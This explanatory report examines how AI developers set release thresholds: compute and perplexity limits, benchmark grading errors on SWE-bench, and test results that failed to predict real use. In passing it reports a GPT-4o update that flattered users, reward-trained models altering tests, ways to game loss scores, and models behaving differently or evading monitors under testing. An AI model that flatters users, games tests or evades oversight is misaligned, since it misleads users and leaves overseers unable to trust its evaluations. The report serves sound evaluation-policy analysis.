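The scores depend on how the researchers chose and weighted the criteria, and they measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The findings about how companies make decisions are more useful. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without such a statement,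 outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its limit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers' safety practices often don't fit established risk management methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent auditors access to confidential information, because published documents rarely contain enough detail to check a company's claims.

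### A proposal for shared thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from a formula for the harm expected each year from one type of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack. Finally, they multiply by s, which reflects how widely the model is available. The value of s is 1 for general public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access.

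Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $100 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 20%, expected harm rises by $200 million to $300 million. Restricting access enough to cut the added harm by 95% would reduce it to $10 million. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one form of release and not under another, which a capability score alone would not show.

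Real estimates are much harder to use. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. They compare this with a $1 billion figure from California's law, although that figure is for a single incident, not a yearly total. Staying below it would mean cutting exposure to about 1.5% of public access. But many of the inputs are their own guesses, and they count no benefit from defenders using the same model. They present the result as an illustration.

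A model would cross their proposed cyber threshold by completing the entire 32-step attack at least some of the time, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts that testers set in advance. No model released before 2026 had done this. The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figure. Crossing it would trigger stronger safeguards, and they stress that it is "not a standalone release rule".

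They also require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. This does not work, because the lower end of the interval they specify (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25%.

A model that can complete the attack can also easily pass the test. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, and if it succeeds 20% of the time, it has an 11% chance. A model that fails all ten stays below the threshold, and is a false pass if it then does harm. More attempts would reduce this risk. A larger computing budget might too, because models succeed more often with more computing.

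For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues do not propose a usable threshold. No single existing test covers the whole process, is still difficult for current models, and has support across companies. There is also almost no history of sophisticated attacks to check the estimates against.

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. That would produce 15 months of progress in 3, or 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the normal rate, also produces 12 extra months of progress, but over a year. Anterola and colleagues took the faster threshold from OpenAI's framework because a model that crosses the most demanding threshold should also have crossed the others.

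This makes agreement easier, but the shared threshold comes late. A company progressing at METR's estimate of about twice the earlier rate would be well short of it, though Anthropic now considers its own threshold crossed. Anterola and colleagues intend the shared threshold as a minimum, and companies could still set stricter ones, but it is less certain that they would under competition.

### Where one score does decide

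One score can decide the outcome of automated checks on ordinary software. In Maiorano's release gate for a marketing assistant, a poor score for citing evidence was enough to reject a version, but approval required more than a good score on one measure.

The RSBI worked similarly in the trial by Tanios and colleagues. A high index could keep a patient from starting a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT), but a low one was not enough to justify removing the breathing tube. The closest AI equivalent is therefore a number that can block a release but is not enough to approve one.

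There is little public evidence that governments or large companies buy AI systems on a single score. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of purchase, which would be a much broader check. Some buyers may well pick whichever model leads a ranking, but they have no reason to publish that.

### The case for a fixed number

The frameworks' reliance on judgement gives critics a good argument for fixed numbers. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons show why. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic accepted that, on a literal reading of the thresholds, "many models already" gave significant help to people developing new weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk it cared about and said it would probably change the wording. It recorded the change in its policy log in May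 (Anthropic, 2026).

The company may have been right, since a threshold that many harmless models cross is not much use. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is correcting a badly worded threshold or moving one that has become inconvenient. By contrast, a change from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be obvious. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that the February 2026 rewrite was designed around flexibility and broke promises that people had relied on.

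A fixed number has other advantages. It is often quick to calculate. Multiplying parameters by training data takes almost no time, while METR's investigation took months and needed confidential access. Outsiders can check the number if they have the inputs. A developer that knows it beforehand can prepare safeguards in time. It also gives staff who want to delay a launch firmer grounds than their own unease. Executives under commercial pressure can usually find a favourable reading of mixed evidence, but they would find it harder to explain away a result that exceeds a numerical limit. A limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would share some of these advantages.

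In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged the problem with judgement, writing that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing more detailed reports on the risk of sabotage, which give outsiders more to examine but don't commit the company to any particular conclusion.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually propose them only as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best first filter available because it tends to rise with capability and regulators can measure it early. They warned against using it alone to choose safeguards because it is an imperfect guide to risk. For instance, a small model trained on unusually good data could be more dangerous than a larger one.

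As a first filter, compute does not need to be very accurate. If it flags a harmless model, the developer has to run unnecessary tests and write unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous model is worse, which favours a low threshold and some way to catch exceptions. The EU rules have both. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and developers can contest the classification of models above it. California's higher threshold spares more developers the work, but on its own it would miss a dangerous model trained with less compute.

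A filter leaves in place the judgement critics worry about. Once a model crosses the line, someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough to release, under the same commercial pressure as before. A fixed number can ensure that the company assesses the model, but not that it acts on a bad result. To constrain that decision too, a developer would have to commit in advance to which results would stop a release, and let outsiders see them.

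## What would a limit based on perplexity misclassify?

A limit based on perplexity alone would stop some weaker AI models and let stronger ones through. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns later. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that companies would promise not to cross, measured partly by perplexity. Less than two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures showing that perplexity ranks some models in the wrong order.

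### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. If so, progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in general. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they show competitors where the company stands.

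Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would decide in advance what counts as better. Pachocki's example of an improvement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

The central passage of Pachocki's essay, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, bases the limits on perplexity "and other measurements" without naming the others. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki acknowledges: companies' scores are hard to compare, perplexity is remote from tests that people can act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how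 low it can go.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

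### How pretraining loss works

During pretraining, a model reads text and gives every possible next fragment a probability. Its loss depends on the probability p that it gave to each fragment that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. Suppose a model gives the next three fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice among slightly more than two equally likely options.

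OpenAI's loss figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

Loss is useful for measuring progress because it falls smoothly, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss since at least 2019. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

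It also reflects better training methods, which a count of computing operations does not. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. A limit on loss could still apply to these models.

However, someone who knows a future model's loss may still not know what the model will be able to do. Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A limit in that range would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and nobody could say beforehand how many harmless models it would stop.

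There may not be much time to decide. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

### Four models and one limit

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions. The model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it is the same whether the later training goes well or badly.

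Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. That index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column below shows what would happen if developers agreed to keep the loss at or above 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Limit at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
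| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit stops GPT-4.5 and allows o3, which scores 12 points higher. It also treats GPT-4o and o1 alike, although they are 15.5 points apart. Similarly, Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scores of 130, 133 and 140, although their losses were nearly identical.

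Suppose the limit is meant to stop every model that scores above 140. It wrongly allows o1 and o3 (false passes) and wrongly stops GPT-4.5 (a false hold), so it is wrong about three of the four models. With no limit at all, there would be only two mistakes. Moving the limit can't reduce the mistakes below two, because any limit that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5, and on these rounded figures no limit can separate GPT-4o from o1.

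This is not an error rate, since Kaplan chose these models to make a point and their losses differ by less than 0.03. Losses across OpenAI's whole series cover a range of more than 0.2. The Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) also does worse among similar patients, such as those who have all passed a spontaneous breathing trial (SBT). Loss would do much better at telling GPT-3.5 from a model released in late 2026.

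Even so, the 0.026 gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 represented more than a year of pretraining progress at the earlier rate of improvement, and reinforcement learning more than made up for it.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's index, and it measures ability rather than danger. Kaplan's comparison shows that perplexity was a poor guide to whether o3 or GPT-4.5 was more capable, but it doesn't show that o3 was more harmful.

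There is also a case for stopping GPT-4.5, because a developer could give a model with a low loss the kind of reinforcement learning that made o3 so capable, and the result might well beat o3. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most. A limit on loss therefore can't show that the models it allows are safe. It makes more sense as a limit on development, which is what Pachocki proposed, than as a test of whether a finished model is fit for release.

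The same gap affects measures of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and companies started to rely more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until February 2026, so anyone who watched only the loss would have missed nearly two years of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

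This weakness was foreseeable, because Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules aimed at the scale of pretraining could fail as companies turned to other ways of improving their models.

### Making the number worse on purpose

Developers normally want a better score than their competitors, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to want a worse one. Kaplan's second objection is that they could easily get a worse score by changing how they train or test the model, without making it less capable.

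A developer could easily make a model look weaker by adding noise to its predictions during the test. Suppose the model has a loss of 0.876, like GPT-4.5, and the noise gives every correct fragment 3% less probability. The loss rises by −ln(0.97), or about 0.03, to 0.906. The model now looks slightly weaker than GPT-4o, but its first choice for the next fragment almost never changes, and the developer can remove the noise afterwards.

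*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) concludes from mathematical analysis that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy.

An auditor who could inspect the test would quickly catch added noise. Larsen and colleagues give an even cruder example, a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct fragments a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They worry more about changes that might have an innocent explanation, such as training the model to predict several fragments at once. They would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

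They still consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe, because it is at least a definite number. They also think companies could tighten the rules as people discovered tricks. Tightening the rules is a reasonable response to blatant cheating, but much less so when a company changes its methods for several reasons and a worse score is only one of them.

### Scores on different scales

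Each company measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training so that the model can't have memorised it. Some code is more repetitive and therefore easier to predict, so a loss of 0.80 at one company may mean something quite different at another. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve alongside OpenAI's, but people can compare only their shapes.

Companies also divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One company splits the passage into 1,000 fragments, for a loss of 0.90 per fragment, and the other splits it into 1,200, for a loss of 0.75. With a limit of 0.80 per fragment, only the second model would have to stop. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to a common limit than they are.

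Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this. The companies would also need a common test, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could create one fairly easily. That organisation would have to keep the test secret from every developer, or models could learn the answers and look stronger than they are.

Comparisons between one company's own models may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its figures may not account for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve, including the recent acceleration, might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the company says its test contains little data. RSBI readings similarly vary with the equipment and the amount of ventilator support, so the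 reliability of a fixed cut-off depends on the rules for taking the measurement.

### What companies would do instead

A limit that stopped companies from improving pretraining would also give them more reason to invest in reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

A model can learn to do whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what its developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. It has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

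This is a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, but it doesn't show that a limit would make things worse overall. Companies already have strong reasons to use more reinforcement learning. It's also uncertain how much further reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may be good enough for companies to build an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find ways around the limit. If they are wrong and progress in reinforcement learning soon slows without better pretraining, the limit would work better than Kaplan expects.

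Another drawback of waiting is that companies could keep inventing better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, then use them all once it was lifted or someone broke it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also raises this problem. Larsen and colleagues call the unused progress an "overhang" and would limit research on pretraining methods too. They still favour Pachocki's proposal, even as it stands, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because a delay gives people time to improve safety even if faster progress follows.

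### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan and Pachocki both want companies to share their loss figures and to slow down when their ability to oversee AI has not kept up. Neither wants perplexity to be the only measure, so Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is an argument against a simpler rule than the one Pachocki proposed. The comparison does show how much would depend on the "other measurements".

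Kaplan would add three of them, as Faisal describes:

- the model's general capability after all its training, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public can't use.

Of the three, the ability to evade monitoring relates most closely to what Pachocki's limits are meant to protect. The effect on research may be the hardest to measure, given how uncertain METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress was.

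Adding a capability limit would reduce the number of mistakes on the four OpenAI models from three to one. If developers had to stop at a loss of 0.89 or an index score of 140, whichever came first, o1 and o3 would no longer get through, but GPT-4.5 would still be stopped by mistake because of its loss. An index limit alone would make no mistakes, because the example defines a mistake by the index. Loss is worth adding only if it gives warning of something the index misses, such as how capable a newly pretrained model could become with more training.

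## Do benchmark scores misclassify AI systems in both directions?

Benchmarks misclassify single answers in both directions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, passes many repairs that are faulty or unacceptable and fails some that are correct. There is less evidence about whole AI systems, and it mostly shows false passes. A fairly clear example is the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, within days of releasing it, although its test results had looked good. There is no equally clear example of a false hold, because a developer that holds a system back seldom finds out what would have happened if it had been released.

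### How SWE-bench Verified grades a repair

Each task starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that a programmer later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own repair. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the system never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the first set checks whether the repair solves the problem, and the second checks that it hasn't broken anything else. The repair counts only if every test passes.

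OpenAI created this version in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, and the company kept 500 that seemed fair. But the tests still came from the original projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular fix, and an AI system may write a different fix. A wrong fix can pass if the tests check too little, and a correct one can fail if they require details of the original.

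### Wrong repairs that pass

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to judge 296 AI-written repairs as they would in their normal work. The repairs came from five models from 2024 and 2025, and 265 of the repairs had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

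METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI repairs, even after adjusting for how strict they were with human work. Its published averages imply a slightly lower figure. The maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing repairs, which is just under 60% of the human rate, so a little over 40% would be false passes. The human rate comes from only 47 fixes, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the share of false passes could be between roughly a quarter and a half.

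Whether all of these are mistakes depends on what the score is meant to measure. Some repairs did not solve the problem or broke other code, but maintainers rejected others for untidy style, which may not matter to someone who only needs a working program. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, and that newer models may do better.

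*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked only at whether repairs worked. The researchers used a language model to write extra tests for code that the original tests had missed. They then had the model write repairs that were wrong but passed, and added tests to catch those too. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). In one task, a program had to convert a password to text before using it. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 faulty repairs passed.

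At first, the stronger tests could make the opposite error and reject valid repairs, because in 53 of the 500 tasks they depended on details of the official fix. Yu and colleagues found these cases by hand and corrected them. Even without those 53 tasks, the extra tests still reject 1,683 repairs, or 15%.

### Correct repairs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that looked for the opposite mistake. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

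The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required solutions to match a detail of the original fix. For example, one test looks for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One original fix solved three problems, but the description covers only one. Models often solved that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

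The 59.4% applies only to tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If the other 418 tasks are sound, a system that repaired everything correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left little room to improve through correct repairs alone.

METR found far fewer false holds. Its maintainers reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected repair in one task (3.7%). The two results are compatible because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct repair, while METR's maintainers judged repairs that had failed, and a repair can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. With only 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

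Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, estimated how often the grader for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, accepts wrong repairs and rejects correct ones. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model set-ups three times on each task, and used a language model to judge whether the repairs worked. The grader accepted wrong repairs 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If these are shares of all the wrong repairs and all the correct ones, the grader had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 91.5%. The Rapid Shallow Breathing Index (RSBI) instead has higher sensitivity than specificity, meaning it is better at passing patients who are ready than at stopping those who aren't. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, and its AI judge may also have made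 mistakes.

OpenAI's later audit of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, also found errors in both directions. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, but engineers judged that tests in 9.4% of the tasks checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

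### From single answers to a system's score

Each of these mistakes is about a single repair, but a system's score combines hundreds of verdicts, so false passes and false holds partly cancel out. The table shows the scores that Datacurve's two error rates would produce for three imaginary systems.

| Tasks the system really solves | Score it would get |
|---|---|
| 26% | 26% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 90% | 69% |

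The first system's score is right even though the grader gets one verdict in eight wrong. The third system solves 90% of the tasks but scores 21 points lower, because it has more correct repairs for the grader to reject. A company that required a score of 70% would turn it away.

Better tests can also lower scores by a similar amount. When Yu and colleagues applied their stronger tests to the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, the average score fell by 14.6 points. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The order stayed broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.82 between the old and new rankings. But a release threshold of 70% would have passed the top five systems under the original tests and none of the 30 under the new ones.

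The same grading error can cause a false hold or a false pass, depending on what the gate is for. If a company wants a capable programming assistant, a grader that rejects correct repairs can cause a false hold. But OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, where greater ability can call for stronger safeguards. There, the error makes a system look less capable than it is and could cause a false pass.

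### An update that scored well

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests that mainly covered malicious users. It also let a small number of users try the new version and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

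The numbers looked good, but OpenAI had to decide whether to delay the release because of a few experts' impressions. It went ahead and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's release tests used several measures, but none of them tracked flattery. Flattery may even have helped the model in the user trial, since people often like a model that agrees with them. The company had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the problem worse. Users' approval was therefore weak evidence that the model was good for them, much as slow breathing is weak evidence that a heavily sedated patient can manage without a ventilator.

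This is OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a failure like this. It is only one case, and people know about it because it went wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine, so the case doesn't show how reliable their impressions are. The company has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when its metrics look good. That should prevent some false passes, but it may also delay some good updates.

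### Chatbots that did worse when people used them

A model can also do well on a test but do badly when people use it for the same task. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

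The researchers also gave the same situations directly to the chatbots, and to language models pretending to be patients who consulted the chatbots.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did about as well as chatbot users at choosing what to do, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

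Much of the information got lost in two stages. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. People then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, only about a third of which were right. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

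Scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the chatbots on 236 medical licensing exam questions that covered the same conditions. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding situation right. Results from the simulated patients only weakly predicted real people's choice of action and did not predict their success at naming conditions.

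Suppose a health service had approved these three chatbots because they named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Whether that was a false pass would depend on what the service wanted the chatbots to do. If it wanted them to help people make better decisions than they would with a search engine, all three would have failed.

The participants weren't ill, though, and the models tested in autumn 2024 are now old. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, found that GPT-5.5 and two other models answered many of them well, but all three underestimated the urgency of some urgent cases. That study didn't involve real users, so it can't show whether people now benefit more from the models. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites three other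 studies in which models also did much better in evaluation than in use.

### A precaution nobody can check

Anthropic took the opposite approach to uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below that level. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards but used them anyway, for the first time.

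Anthropic released Opus 4 but held back some of what it could do. It used more than 100 security measures to protect the model from theft. Separate programs checked questions and answers and blocked a narrow range of information about such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the blocking could sometimes affect legitimate questions. Researchers can count these mistakes by checking a sample of blocked questions.

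It is much harder to tell whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. If nobody used the model in an attack, it may have been harmless without them, or they may have worked. Anthropic did not release an unprotected version for comparison, which would have created the risk the safeguards were meant to prevent.

Even an unprotected release might have shown very little, because such attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1% a year with a harmless model and 2% with a dangerous one. A year without an attack is then 99% likely with the harmless model and 98% likely with the dangerous one, so it would barely help to tell them apart.

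Further tests could show whether Opus 4 was able to give dangerous help, and Anthropic said it would keep testing and might relax the safeguards. But they would not show whether anyone would have used that help to cause harm. Even if the model was harmless, the decision to apply the safeguards may have been reasonable given what Anthropic knew at the time. Doctors can likewise be right to wait for another test even if the patient turns out to have been ready.

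### Why scores mislead

Sometimes a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were of disputed ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% included questions chosen because they were readily available.

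Benchmarks built from convenient questions can misrepresent what a model can do. For example, some reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles larger ones. Only 53% of the papers in the review offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covered academic papers up to 2024, so the tests that companies use before releases may be better or worse.

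Answers can also leak into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its tasks and their solutions are public. OpenAI used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes. When Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID number, it gave the exact change the original programmer had made.

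Leaked answers are particularly useful on unfair tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. For one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added a setting, which the tests required but was missing from the description. A model that has memorized the original fix can therefore pass where an equally good programmer would fail.

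Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Poor instructions can instead make a model look less capable than it is. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 scripted conversations. Without special instructions, the models gave advice before asking for more information in 9 of the 12 first replies. With a short added instruction that contained no medical facts about the case, they did so in none. This shows that a test can measure the instructions as much as the model, though it doesn't prove that the advice became safer.

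Scores also depend on the software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that in February 2026 the organisation made major improvements to its set-up for running the test, so scores from before and after that date may differ even between equally capable models. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Finally, a benchmark stops distinguishing between models when it becomes too easy, which Ho and colleagues say usually happens within years or even months. By their estimates, OpenAI's o3 was clearly more capable than o1, but their formula predicts scores of 92% and 91% on WinoGrande, which is easy for both. On a test of the right difficulty, the same difference in capability would produce a gap of almost six points. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but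 both would score zero on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that by early 2026 the top five models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 1.3 points of each other, although their scores on a science reasoning test were spread over 9.1 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so for a model scoring near 80%, the choice of tasks alone could move the score by about 3.5 points in either direction. If a company set its pass mark within that 1.3-point range, luck would largely decide which of the five models passed.

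## Where does the comparison between patients and AI systems break down?

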